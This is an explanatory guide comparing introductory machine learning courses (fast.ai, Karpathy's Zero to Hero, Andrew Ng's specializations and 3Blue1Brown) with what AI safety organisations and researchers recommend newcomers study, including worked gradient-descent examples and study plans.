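# Machine learning courses recommended before technical AI safety work: fast.ai, Zero to Hero, Andrew Ng and 3Blue1Brown

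## What BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours and ARENA ask newcomers to learn

Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended and resist misuse, while policy work deals with laws, standards and institutions. People often advise newcomers to technical safety to start by learning some machine learning, in which programs get their behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Four free or cheap resources recur in that advice: *Practical Deep Learning for Coders*, from the teaching group fast.ai; *Neural Networks: Zero to Hero*, a lecture series by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI; the courses of Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI; and the neural network videos of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics channel on YouTube.

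Most technical safety work is experimental. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, an undated career review with some passages from 2023, it involves testing current models for risks, trying out ways to reduce them, and a lot of programming. A researcher may build a test of whether a model can deceive people, look inside the model for the computation behind an answer, or design controls that would prevent harm even from an unsafe model. All of this involves running, changing or training a neural network, so the researcher has to know how one works. Theoretical researchers instead prove theorems or reason about how future systems might behave, which takes less engineering, but there are fewer of these jobs.

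### Basic terms

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, whose values are learned from data. In *How Does AI Learn?*, Jones (2024) introduces the idea with an estate agent who fits a line, y = ax + b, to past sale prices. The parameters a and b correspond to the weights, and the agent can find them by trial and improvement, starting from random values. A large language model (LLM) has billions of weights, far too many to find this way.

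Gradient descent replaces the guessing with repeated small changes to each weight, in the direction that lowers the error. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the error, or "loss", and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. Suppose the line starts at a = 1 and b = 0, and a house of size 2 sold for 5, in convenient units. The line predicts 2, so the squared error is 9. Its derivative is −12 with respect to a and −6 with respect to b. With a learning rate of 0.01, a rises to 1.12 and b to 0.06, the prediction moves to 2.30, and the squared error falls to 7.29. Backpropagation computes these derivatives in a network of many layers, using the chain rule of calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the error.

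The remaining terms need less explanation.

- PyTorch is the Python library in which researchers write most machine learning code.
- A transformer is the neural network design behind large language models.
- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data.
- Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the outcomes of its actions.
- Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model; "mechanistic" interpretability looks for the steps of its computation.
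- Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do.
- Research engineering is writing and running the code for experiments on models.
- Top-down teaching starts from a working model and explains its parts later, as fast.ai does. Bottom-up teaching builds up from the parts, as Zero to Hero does.

### What each organisation asks for now

BlueDot Impact, a London-based nonprofit founded in 2022, runs free online courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Its main technical course, *Technical AI Safety*, took 30 hours over six days or six weeks as of late November 2026. For each unit, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join about eight others on Zoom for a two-hour discussion with an expert. The subjects include mechanistic interpretability, evaluations, AI control, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model with rewards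 based on people's judgements of its answers.

BlueDot aims its technical course at researchers, software engineers and promising people early in their careers, but asks for little background. Applicants should know roughly how developers train and fine-tune LLMs, that data, algorithms and computing power drive progress, and that gradient descent optimises a network's "reward function" (most textbooks say it minimises a loss). BlueDot considers its two-hour AI Foundations course enough for anyone who lacks this background. That course assumes only high school mathematics, and BlueDot designed it for people who need to judge how robust a safety technique is. Exercises on the mathematics of gradient descent and backpropagation are optional. None of the four outside resources appears on the technical course's page.

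80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. It compiled its advisers' most common suggestions in *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?*, a list of 67 resources from June 2025. The list includes Karpathy's Zero to Hero, with a note that his other videos and 3Blue1Brown's deep learning videos also suit beginners. It also includes Google's machine learning course and the Deep Learning Curriculum by Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, but nothing from fast.ai or Ng. It doesn't recommend an order or estimate how many hours each resource takes.

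The 80,000 Hours career review recommends learning Python first, then calculus, linear algebra and some probability, and then machine learning. It treats the mathematics as much less important than programming and basic practical machine learning. For calculus, linear algebra and neural networks, the reviewer suggests starting with 3Blue1Brown's videos. The review then lists introductory courses, including fast.ai and "the various courses at deeplearning.ai", which is Ng's company, though it doesn't name Ng. For those who want more detail, it lists university courses from MIT and NYU. It mentions Karpathy only for "Pong from Pixels", an essay on reinforcement learning. As a first exercise in PyTorch, the reviewer suggests building a small network that classifies handwritten characters. The reviewer also recommends Hilton's curriculum, but warns that it is "probably very challenging without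 mentorship" and discloses that Hilton is their brother.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp in London that teaches the engineering side of safety research. It expected to take around 30 people for its ninth round, scheduled for 5 October to 6 November 2026. It looked for applicants who code well in Python, know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, care about AI safety and have a good idea of how they might contribute to it. It selected participants through a written form, a coding assessment and an interview. A few weeks before the start, it planned to send them about eight hours of preparatory reading and exercises on PyTorch, linear algebra and einops, a library for rearranging arrays of numbers.

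ARENA's first week, "week 0", is optional for people who already know the material. It covers PyTorch, backpropagation, refinements of gradient descent such as the Adam optimiser, networks for images, and two older kinds of generative model. This is roughly the content of an introductory deep learning course, taught in five days. In week 1 participants build their own version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and then study it with TransformerLens, a library for reading a transformer's internal values. One topic is a published analysis of how GPT-2 picks the right name to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to". Others are linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from the internal values, and steering vectors, which researchers add to those values to shift a model's behaviour.

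Week 2 covers reinforcement learning, from basic policy gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely, to RLHF and other techniques for training language models. In week 3, participants write a multiple-choice benchmark and run it on current models with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation library. They also build agents out of language models. They spend the last week on a research project, most often replicating a paper. On most of the early days, participants work through structured programming exercises in pairs, with only a few readings.

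ARENA's announcement includes none of the four resources. ARENA receives far more applications than it has places, so it also publishes its materials for people to study alone or in groups, at their own pace.

| Page and date | fast.ai | Zero to Hero | Ng's courses | 3Blue1Brown | Other preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, technical course page, November 2026 | No | No | No | No | Two-hour AI Foundations course |
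| 80,000 Hours, resource list, June 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Google's course, Hilton's curriculum, ARENA's curriculum |
| 80,000 Hours, career review, undated, partly 2023 | Yes | No | Yes, through deeplearning.ai | Yes | Python, mathematics, university courses |
| ARENA, call for applicants to the autumn 2026 round | No | No | No | No | Good Python, some mathematics, eight hours of reading and exercises |

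### How the recommendations changed

A careers document from AGI Safety Fundamentals, the programme out of which BlueDot's courses grew, describes fast.ai's course as the "default option" for someone who decides to take a machine learning course. This is the firmest endorsement of any of the four courses, and the oldest. It appears in a later, unsigned part of the document, not in the opening excerpt from *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, a guide by Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR AI. The document almost certainly dates from 2022, because its newest readings are from that year and one link is tagged for the programme's 2022 round. *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), a reading list for a safety fellowship, includes a 2022 text by the researcher Richard Ngo called "Careers in alignment", which may be the same document.

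The alternatives to fast.ai in 2022 were Google's crash course, university courses from Stanford and NYU, OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning, and Hilton's curriculum. Zero to Hero, whose first lecture came out only that year, was not among them. The programme did not require participants to finish fast.ai before joining, but recommended it as one of the "default actions" they might plan as next steps in their careers, along with replicating papers and applying for internships.

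BlueDot and its forerunner have long had low entry requirements. *AI and the years ahead*, the first unit of BlueDot's earlier alignment course, had about two hours of material, including two 3Blue1Brown videos on what a neural network is and on gradient descent. *How AI systems work*, the opening unit of its introductory course on transformative AI, made the first video optional and Jones's article required. A basic grasp of neural networks and gradient descent gave applicants an advantage for AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, a five-day BlueDot course whose final round was in February 2025. Programming and machine learning skills were "not hard prerequisites", and BlueDot sent people who wanted them to a separate page of courses and textbooks. The two-hour primer of November 2026 therefore continues an old policy, and the 2022 endorsement of fast.ai is not evidence that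 BlueDot cut its requirements from a full course to two hours.

80,000 Hours recommends fast.ai and deeplearning.ai in its career review, but its 2025 list drops both and adds Zero to Hero. An earlier version of that list, *Technical AI safety upskilling resources*, has the same machine learning courses as the current one. 80,000 Hours doesn't explain the change, but it is probably because Zero to Hero leads up to building a small language model, and language models have become the main object of safety research. The 2025 list still links to the career review as a guide to entering the field, so newcomers who follow the link will find a different set of courses.

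ARENA has changed its format and entry requirements. The second round, in May 2023, lasted six weeks, and ARENA described its mission as preparing people for full-time careers as research engineers in AI safety. For the fifth round, in spring 2025, ARENA wanted applicants to have "relatively strong maths skills"; by the ninth, it wanted "some knowledge of the maths needed for modern AI". The later wording is milder, but the coding assessment still tests applicants' programming.

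### Why the lists differ

The three organisations prepare people for different activities. BlueDot participants need to follow discussions. For example, they might read that a developer fine-tuned a model to refuse dangerous requests, and ask how the refusals might fail. This requires a correct understanding of training, but no coding. BlueDot's Technical AI Safety Project Sprint does require coding experience, because participants in this 30-hour course make a technical contribution of their own.

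80,000 Hours writes for people who are still choosing a path, some of whom will end up in theory, in engineering or outside the field, so a broad range of courses suits them. The review also treats the first courses as a test of fit. Readers can try some Python, some linear algebra and then a little deep learning to find out whether they like the work before committing to it. Gleave's guide distinguishes four skills: software engineering, machine learning implementation (turning a research idea into a working model), research direction, and theory. Research engineers need a lot of implementation and some software engineering. Gleave thinks strong software engineers can typically learn implementation, though the different style of development takes time to get used to. Research direction and theory take much longer to learn, and people learn them by working with experienced researchers.

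ARENA trains people in implementation, so they need to be able to program before they start. Someone who can explain gradient descent but cannot debug a Python program would get stuck on the first morning of exercises. ARENA does not require a machine learning course because good programmers who know what a matrix is can pick up the rest in week 0.

Employers have asked for more than BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours or ARENA do. 80,000 Hours quotes Google DeepMind's safety team, whose rough test for research engineers is whether they can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to interview anyone who could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Because requirements vary so much between roles, 80,000 Hours advises finding out what a role needs before studying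 for hundreds of hours.

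## What each course teaches and what it leaves out

The four resources differ in format as much as in content. 3Blue1Brown has a few hours of animated explanation and no programming exercises. Ng's two main programmes total more than 220 hours of videos and guided exercises. The top-down fast.ai and the bottom-up Zero to Hero each have about 14 hours of video.

### 3Blue1Brown

Grant Sanderson released the first chapters of *Neural Networks*, a series on his channel 3Blue1Brown, in October and November 2017. They use a network that recognises handwritten digits to explain what a neural network is and how gradient descent trains it. Two further chapters explain backpropagation, first in pictures and then in calculus. In April 2024 Sanderson added a chapter on the overall structure of transformers and another on attention, the mechanism that moves information between words in a transformer.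 A later chapter covers how language models might store facts. Separate series on the channel teach linear algebra and calculus.

Teachers and programmers disagree about how clear the videos are. The software developer Simon Willison called the attention chapter "by far the clearest explanation" of the subject (Willison 2024, in *3Blue1Brown*). Course notes from Calvin University highly recommend the channel for mathematics but rate the neural network videos as less intuitive than Sanderson's usual work. The notes may refer to the 2017 chapters, in which case both opinions could be right. Someone who has watched the series can follow a conversation about training or attention but has not yet trained a model.

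### Andrew Ng's specializations

Ng created the *Machine Learning Specialization*, a three-course programme for beginners, with Eddy Shyu, Aarti Bagul and Geoff Ladwig. It replaced his original machine learning course, which 4.8 million people have taken since 2012, and was available by August 2022 (TechRepublic, *Machine Learning Specialization*, 2022). Learners need only basic programming (loops, functions, if/else statements) and school algebra.

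Much of the programme covers linear and logistic regression, decision trees, clustering, anomaly detection and recommender systems, all of which are older than today's large neural networks. Learners also build a neural network in TensorFlow, Google's alternative to PyTorch, and a simple reinforcement learning model. Each lesson starts with a picture and an intuitive explanation, then gives the code, and leaves the mathematics to optional videos. DeepLearning.AI lists the programme at 94 hours and 47 minutes, but also says it takes ten weeks at five hours a week, which is 50 hours. People can audit it for free without a certificate, or get one with a Pro membership, which costs $25 to $30 a month.

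The *Deep Learning Specialization*, which Ng made with Kian Katanforoosh and Younes Bensouda Mourri, is harder and longer, at about 127 hours over five courses. It requires intermediate Python and recommends some linear algebra and basic machine learning. Learners build networks for images and for sequences such as text and sound, and study ways to make training faster and more reliable. One short course covers how to run a machine learning project, including how to find the sources of a model's errors. In October 2026, Coursera listed 36 hours for the course on image networks and 37 for the one on sequences. The sequence course starts with recurrent networks, the older design that transformers have largely replaced.

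The last update that DeepLearning.AI describes, from April 2021, moved the assignments to TensorFlow 2 and added transformers to the fifth course, with exercises on their architecture and on using them to answer questions. Graduates can build and tune many kinds of network, but they will have to learn PyTorch before working with most safety code, which involves new syntax more than new ideas.

Ng's recent teaching has moved towards applications. By mid-2026 DeepLearning.AI offered more than 150 programmes, according to *Courses* on Ng's website, and the newest included short courses on agents and on programming with AI. One short course, about an hour long, teaches learners to code attention in PyTorch. In July 2026 Coursera invested $100 million in Ng's new company, LearnVector, for roughly a third of it, according to Axios' *Coursera investing $100 million in Andrew Ng's new startup* (2026).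 The company is building one-to-one AI tutoring, and its *A new AI company from Andrew Ng* promises products to show by early 2027.

### fast.ai

fast.ai released the current edition of its course in July 2022. The announcement, *A new edition* (2022), describes a complete rewrite that took two years, with more interactive exercises and a wider range of software, including Hugging Face's library of ready-made transformers. The course has nine lessons of about 90 minutes, plus a free book in the form of notebooks that learners can run and change. It requires about a year of programming experience and high school mathematics. Learners don't need their own hardware, because free online services are enough for the exercises.

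In Jeremy Howard's *Practical Deep Learning*, learners start with a complete, working network and then, as he puts it, "gradually dig deeper and deeper" into how its tools work. By the end of the second lesson, they have trained a model on data they collected themselves and put it online. Later they work with text, tables and film recommendations, and adapt a transformer to detect similar concepts in patent applications. The course also covers the foundations, but late, by having learners write gradient descent and a full training loop from scratch.

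A second part, for more experienced students, adds over 30 hours of video and leads up to Stable Diffusion, an image generator. When people recommend "fast.ai" without saying more, they usually mean the first part. Someone who finishes that part will have used a transformer without writing one, and can fine-tune an existing model on new data and test whether it works.

### Zero to Hero

Karpathy's Zero to Hero requires solid Python and a vague memory of school calculus. The eight lectures on the course page total 14 hours and 32 minutes, and in each one he writes code that the learner can copy, run and change.

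1. The first lecture builds micrograd, a small program that does backpropagation, and trains a tiny network with it.
2. The second introduces PyTorch and a language model that predicts the next letter of a name from the current letter alone.
3. The third replaces this model with a small neural network, and covers learning rates, overfitting and the division of data into training and test sets.
4. The fourth looks inside the network during training, to see what goes wrong when its internal values are too large or too small.
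5. In the fifth, the learner works out every step of backpropagation by hand for a two-layer network, without PyTorch's automatic version.
6. The sixth makes the network deeper.
7. The seventh builds a GPT, a transformer that generates text.
8. The eighth builds a tokenizer, the separate program that cuts text into the chunks a language model reads, and traces several odd failures of language models to it.

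The course page still ends with "ongoing". A learner's guide, *The Zero-to-Hero Lecture Arc*, includes a ninth lecture, in which Karpathy reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, and puts the total at about 30 hours. Most of the extra time is probably the learner's own coding. Calvin University suggests watching the first lecture once for the concepts, doing the exercises, and then watching it again and writing the code. That would roughly double the viewing time. Someone who completes the series this way can write and train a small language model and explain every line of its code.

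Karpathy has since released two programs that extend the course. The first, nanochat, came out on 13 October 2025. Willison's *nanochat* (2025) reports that it was about 8,000 lines long and trained a small chatbot in four hours on rented hardware for about $100. By spring 2026, Karpathy's *nanochat* page listed the cost of a model as capable as GPT-2 as $48, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The second program, released in February 2026, is much smaller. Karpathy's *microgpt* explains how 200 lines of plain Python, without machine learning libraries, can train a GPT with 4,192 weights to invent names.

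nanochat was also going to be the final project of LLM101n, a course that Karpathy's company Eureka Labs was developing, as the original *nanochat* page stated. In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic to work on using Claude to speed up research on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model (Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026)). Eureka Labs paused its work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic to supercharge Claude’s pre-training with AI*. Karpathy plans to return to education at some point, The Decoder reported, but newcomers shouldn't wait for LLM101n.

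### One training step, four ways

One training step shows how the courses differ in teaching style. Take a model with one weight and one constant, y = wx + b, where x = 2, w = 3 and b = 1. It outputs 7. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is (7 − 5)² = 4.

Micrograd computes the derivatives used in gradient descent by breaking the calculation into simple operations. For each operation, it stores the result and the local derivative, which is how fast the result changes with each input.

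| Operation | Result | Local derivative |
|---|---|---|
| u = w · x | 6 | 2 with respect to w (the value of x) |
| y = u + b | 7 | 1 with respect to u, 1 with respect to b |
| d = y − 5 | 2 | 1 with respect to y |
| L = d² | 4 | 4 with respect to d (that is, 2d) |

The program then uses the chain rule to work back from the error L to w and b, multiplying the local derivatives along the way. The gradient is 4 · 1 · 1 = 4 for b and 4 · 1 · 1 · 2 = 8 for w. With a learning rate of 0.01, w falls by 0.08 to 2.92 and b by 0.04 to 0.96. The model now outputs 6.80, and the error is 3.24.

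If a number affects the error in more than one way, the program has to add up the contributions to its gradient. Karpathy's example is L = ab + a, with a = 2 and b = 3. The gradient of a is 4, with 3 coming from the product ab and 1 from the separate a term. PyTorch gives the same answer using the same algorithm, but it works on whole arrays of numbers at once, which makes it fast enough for large models.

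3Blue1Brown would animate the step as a move downhill on a surface whose height is the error, and show how a small change in w passes through to L. Ng would draw a similar picture, then give a few lines of Python that update w and b, with the derivation in an optional video. A fast.ai learner would first train an image classifier, with the library repeating this step many times out of sight, and only later adjust a simple model by hand and write the update themselves. Karpathy would have the learner write the program that fills in the table above, check its gradients against PyTorch's, and some lectures later do the same work by hand for a much larger calculation.

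### How the courses compare with what safety work uses

The table below compares the courses on seven things that technical safety researchers do or need to know. It covers Ng's two specializations and the first part of fast.ai, but not the short courses or later releases.

| Used in safety work | 3Blue1Brown | Ng | fast.ai | Zero to Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing a transformer | Explains it, no code | Yes, in TensorFlow | Uses a ready-made one | Yes, in PyTorch |
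| Interpretability | One chapter on how models may store facts | No | No | Only checks on the health of training |
| Reinforcement learning on language models | No | Basics only, not on language models | No | No |
| Evaluations | No | Accuracy on test data | Accuracy on test data | Error on test data |
| Building agents | No | No | No | No |
| Running and debugging experiments | No | Yes, in guided exercises | Yes, on the learner's own data | Yes, on small language models |
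| Safety itself | No | No | No, though the book covers data ethics | No |

A learner can fill some of these gaps with another course on the list. Zero to Hero supplies the code that 3Blue1Brown lacks, gives Ng's students practice in PyTorch, and shows fast.ai students how to build the transformer they have only used. Zero to Hero students mostly train models on a prepared list of names, so they get little practice in collecting messy data or deciding what a model is for. fast.ai is strong on both. Of the four, only Ng's courses teach basic reinforcement learning. They also cover the older statistical methods most thoroughly, though those methods matter less for work on language models.

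All four courses leave out most of what is particular to safety research. They teach learners to measure how often a model is right on data like its training data. Safety researchers more often need to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, or would do it if it had the chance, and they have to design the situation that would reveal this. Knowing how attention works is necessary for interpretability, but the courses don't teach methods for finding out what a particular trained model has learned. None of them covers how to reward a language model for its answers, or how to give one tools and let it act.

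nanochat closes part of this gap. It includes scripts for fine-tuning, for reinforcement learning and for testing the model on standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. It is also good practice in running experiments. Karpathy likes to change something in the code, train a 12-layer model for about five minutes on eight graphics processors, and see whether the result improved. But nanochat is a body of code with notes, and a beginner would have to work out most of the lessons alone. Its benchmarks measure ability, not dangerous behaviour. DeepLearning.AI's short courses on agents likewise teach people to build them, which is useful for safety work but is only the first half of testing whether they are safe.

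For the rest, newcomers need material made for safety researchers, such as ARENA's exercises or BlueDot's course, which covers the ideas without the code. ML Safety Scholars, a 2022 programme, taught five weeks of machine learning and deep learning, then three weeks on the safety topics its organisers thought were missing: how accidents happen in complex systems, attacks that fool a model, hidden "trojan" behaviours, honesty, and the tendency to seek power. The organisers suggested Ng's original course only as optional preparation, because it was more conceptual and less mathematical than the MIT course they started with.

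### Top-down and bottom-up teaching

The argument for top-down teaching is mainly about motivation and time. Machine Learning Mastery's *Practical Deep Learning for Coders (Review)* points out that the traditional approach of teaching linear algebra, calculus and optimisation before any neural networks can take years, and that most of the theory doesn't help beginners get good results quickly. Howard adds that people understand an idea better when they already know what it is for. One of his examples is Isaac Dimitrovsky, who had tried machine learning for a couple of years before fast.ai made it "click", and who later won an international competition on scoring joint damage in X-rays. Howard picked this example to promote the course, so it shows that the method can work, but not how often.

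The educator Justin Skycak replies that people can't learn technical material by working backwards from it. *Bottom-Up Versus Top-Down Arguments in Machine Learning Education* uses backpropagation as its example. A student who doesn't know calculus asks what the curly "d" means, then why the derivatives multiply, and so on. The answers produce a list of things to study, but it has gaps because the student doesn't know the subject well enough to see what is missing. Skycak thinks most people in this position give up. The post also includes a message from a self-taught software engineer who started with fast.ai, found that going deeper required mathematics, and went back to school algebra.

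The engineer's story is weaker evidence against fast.ai than it looks, because the course requires high school mathematics and the engineer had dropped out of high school. The course also seems to have given the engineer a reason to learn the rest. Skycak accepts this and compares the experience to an early stage of exploring a subject before committing to it.

Skycak defends bottom-up teaching by arguing that beginners learn a new skill faster in small, well-supported steps than in a project that requires ten new skills at once. In this view, projects are useful later, to combine what a student already knows. Skycak reports years of success teaching high school students this way, including one who won a $250,000 science prize. This is also a selected success, and Skycak was developing a machine learning course based on the same approach.

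Zero to Hero hardly suffers from the usual problem with starting from the foundations, which is that learners may quit before they make anything that works, or spend months on mathematics they never use. That is a reasonable worry about a long sequence of mathematics courses, but Karpathy's learners train a small network in the first lecture and pick up the necessary calculus as they go. The course builds its code from the bottom up, but it may still be too quick for Skycak, who wants students to master the mathematics first.

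Skycak also suggests a compromise, which is to plan top-down by working out which subjects the goal requires, then learn each one bottom-up. Skycak thinks much of the disagreement is about what counts as knowing machine learning. Someone who wants to fine-tune a model and test its answers can learn much of what they need in fast.ai's order. An interpretability researcher has to work with a transformer's internal values every day, so it makes more sense for them to build a transformer from its parts early on.

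## How much machine learning to study before starting safety work

Advice on how much to study ranges from two hours of videos to 1,400 hours of coursework and projects. Much of the gap comes from advisers having different jobs in mind, but they also disagree about how people learn to do research.

### Starting with the concepts

MIT's student alignment group runs an AI safety reading group with no formal prerequisites. Newcomers to machine learning can prepare with *Week 0*, an optional set of resources. As of August 2026, its goals were to explain at a high level how neural networks are trained and to describe the basic architecture of a transformer. The group considers the first six chapters of 3Blue1Brown's neural network series, about two hours in all, "fully sufficient" for both. It offers Karpathy's first lecture as an extra and expects most participants to skip the week. The group's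 web page is undated.

The MIT group, like BlueDot with its two-hour primer, wants people to understand the ideas rather than build anything. Many jobs require no more than that. A career adviser who has spoken with hundreds of people about working on AI risk thinks it is often enough to know what a transformer is and why it matters. The adviser's own standard is being able to hold a 30-minute conversation that shows a grasp of the core problems and a few possible solutions, though research-heavy roles require more.

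People who only watch videos may overestimate what they have learned. A machine learning engineer, commenting on one of the longer study guides, doubted that 3Blue1Brown's videos could teach even single-variable calculus without exercises. This matters little in a reading group, where confused participants can ask questions and will have lost only two hours if the videos aren't enough. But a participant who then decides to do technical research still has almost all of the practical work to do.

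### A minimum, then research

Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has argued for years that people study too much before they start. Nanda and Smith, in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, write that people "wildly overestimate" the core skills they need. The guide is undated but probably from 2022, because it describes Karpathy's first lecture as new. Nanda and Smith call fast.ai a good introduction but "a fair bit more effort than is necessary", and suggest concentrating on Karpathy's lecture instead. Their minimum has four parts:

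- **Mathematics:** linear algebra, basic probability, gradients and the chain rule.
- **Python:** about the first third of a set of 100 exercises in NumPy, a library for arrays of numbers.
- **PyTorch:** enough to fit a line to data on a graphics processor.
- **Transformers:** filling in a template until it becomes a working GPT-2 that passes the tests supplied with it.

In linear algebra, they want learners to understand a change of basis, which means describing the same vector with different coordinates. For example, if two of a model's internal values are 3 and 1, the coordinates along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 2 and 1, because 2 · (1, 1) + 1 · (1, −1) = (3, 1). A researcher who looks at the original values one at a time could miss a concept that the model represents along the direction (1, 1).

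In an earlier version of the guide, Nanda and Smith suggested a harder final exercise, coding and training a tiny GPT-2. The template and video tutorials came later, and the guide now directs readers to a newer guide as a better starting point.

The most recent of these guides, Nanda's *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), recommends spending at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics, so part-time learners can take longer. In that time, learners code a transformer and study the main interpretability methods, such as activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Nanda assumes they already know basic Python and introductory machine learning, so the month doesn't replace a first course. After the month, learners spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects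 of one to five days each. They then work in sprints of one or two weeks and drop each project at the end of its sprint unless it is going very well.

One of his exercises is to make a "happiness" steering vector for GPT-2. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs GPT-2 on them, and records its internal values at a middle layer. The vector v is the average of these values for the happy prompts minus their average for the sad ones. The learner then adds αv to that layer while GPT-2 writes, and asks another language model to rate how happy the text is. The learner has to try several values of α, which sets the strength, because the results vary a lot.

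Nanda's main argument is that newcomers should first practise the skills that give quick feedback, and borrow their early ideas from existing papers. A researcher finds out within minutes or hours whether an experiment's code works, but may need months to find out whether an idea was good. Newcomers also learn from a project which gaps in their knowledge matter. When a reader asked how long to spend choosing a research area before learning the basics, Nanda replied that a weekend project would probably teach them more about their fit than a lot of reading.

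A learner makes a similar case in *Learning as much Deep Learning math as I could in 24 hours*, reporting that two days of real effort achieved more than the previous seven months. But someone who knew far more had spent half an hour choosing the videos and pointing out what to skip, which is help that most people studying alone don't have. The learner thinks it saved tens of hours.

Gabriel Mukobi, who has supported students in Stanford's alignment group, set out a 12-hour study plan for people who already know some coding, calculus and linear algebra in *ML Safety Research Advice* (2024), written under the name Gabe M.

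| Subject | Material | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra | 3Blue1Brown's linear algebra series | 3 |
| Neural networks | 3Blue1Brown's neural network series | 2 |
| Backpropagation | Material from Stanford's CS231n course | 0.5 |
| Backpropagation | Karpathy's lecture on micrograd | 2.5 |
| Transformers and language models | Karpathy's introductory talk on large language models | 1 |
| Transformers and language models | Jay Alammar's *The Illustrated Transformer* | 1 |
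| Transformers and language models | Karpathy's lecture on building a GPT | 2 |

Afterwards, a learner could explain gradient descent, work through backpropagation in a small network and follow the code of a small GPT, but would probably struggle to write a small GPT unaided. The plan skips the five Zero to Hero lectures between micrograd and the GPT, including the introduction to PyTorch, and leaves almost no time for exercises. The learner would not have fine-tuned a model, collected data, or run an interpretability experiment or a safety evaluation.

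In the same post, Mukobi recommends one or two classes, such as fast.ai or a Stanford course on language processing, followed by many manageable projects with good collaborators or a mentor. Mukobi doesn't claim that 12 hours is enough for research, but does warn, "Beware of studying too much." For experimental work, Mukobi thinks basic probability, partial derivatives, the chain rule and some matrix algebra are enough. The post is dated 23 July 2024 and hasn't been updated since.

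Skycak's objection that early projects overwhelm beginners applies here too, but Nanda's suggestions for first projects partly answer it. One is to try a published method for finding the direction in a model's internal values that controls its refusals on a new model, using the same data. He advises beginners to avoid highly technical papers and anything that needs a lot of computing power, and is happy for them to stop for half a day to learn background. This should work for people who can already program and know roughly how a network learns, but Skycak's objection seems right for someone still learning Python.

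Starting research also takes less preparation than getting a job. Nanda writes that his guide prepares people for independent research and is often good enough for academic labs, but that most companies want much stronger engineering skills. Weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down otherwise promising researchers.

In July 2026, Nanda's guide still listed its last update as 2 September 2025, although he had added links in December 2025 to posts on his more pragmatic approach to interpretability. He expected its advice on using language models to go out of date quickly. He has also changed his mind about what to study, and now considers finding the circuit behind one behaviour, as in the GPT-2 names analysis that ARENA teaches, worth learning about but no longer enough for a new contribution.

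### Foundations in stages

Mukobi wrote a far longer plan, "Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering", before the 12-hour one. It probably dates from the second half of 2022, since it links to Stable Diffusion but suggests trying GPT-3 rather than ChatGPT. It divides the route to a research engineering job into seven levels of at least 100 to 200 hours each. The total of 700 to 1,400 hours would take 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week.

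| Level | Subject | What the learner should be able to show at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI safety | A finished introductory reading group, a piece of writing shared for feedback, and a view on the arguments for AI risk |
| 2 | Software engineering | Solutions to basic programming problems, and a personal project on GitHub |
| 3 | Machine learning | A simple neural network, trained and tested on a standard task such as recognising digits |
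| 4 | Deep learning | Backpropagation and gradient descent written from scratch, and one to three projects of 10 to 20 hours each |
| 5 | Transformers | A GPT-2 or similar model written from scratch that gives the same outputs as the original when loaded with its weights |
| 6 | Reimplementing papers | The key results of at least five papers |
| 7 | Original experiments | At least five research questions of their own, and shared results |

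Courses by Ng, fast.ai, Karpathy and 3Blue1Brown all appear at levels 3 and 4, so someone who has finished one of them is about halfway. The later levels are there because researchers and engineers at most of the organisations then doing experimental safety work, including Anthropic, DeepMind and Redwood Research, all told Mukobi that implementing a recent paper efficiently was a sign of a strong candidate and good practice for the job. A learner who can't yet write a transformer won't be able to implement most such papers.

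Some of the guide's numbers were guesses. It originally allotted 10 to 20 hours for reimplementing a paper, until a reader pointed out that DeepMind's test allowed a few hundred. Mukobi replied that the figure was "mostly a made-up number" and removed it. At the time, Mukobi wasn't yet a research engineer and hadn't done everything on the list.

Hilton's Deep Learning Curriculum starts later, because he wrote it for people who already know the basics of deep learning. In *deep learning curriculum solutions*, a learner has published answers to exercises from four of its stages:

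1. For transformers, the learner wrote a model that reverses part of a sequence, and trained another on the complete works of Shakespeare.
2. For scaling laws, the learner trained image networks of different sizes to recognise digits, and plotted how their error fell as they grew.
3. For parallel training, the learner split the data between several processors and compared the result with ordinary training.
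4. For reinforcement learning, the learner trained one program to balance a pole on a moving cart and another to land a simulated spacecraft.

The second exercise tests whether L = aN^(−b), where L is the model's error, N is its size, and a and b are constants. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, ln L = ln a − b ln N. If b were 0.1, doubling the model's size would lower its error by about 7%. Researchers use such lines to predict how a larger model will perform before training it, a method none of the four introductory courses covers.

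Hilton wrote his curriculum in 2022 and was still revising it in 2023, judging by its early 2024 listing on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source code.

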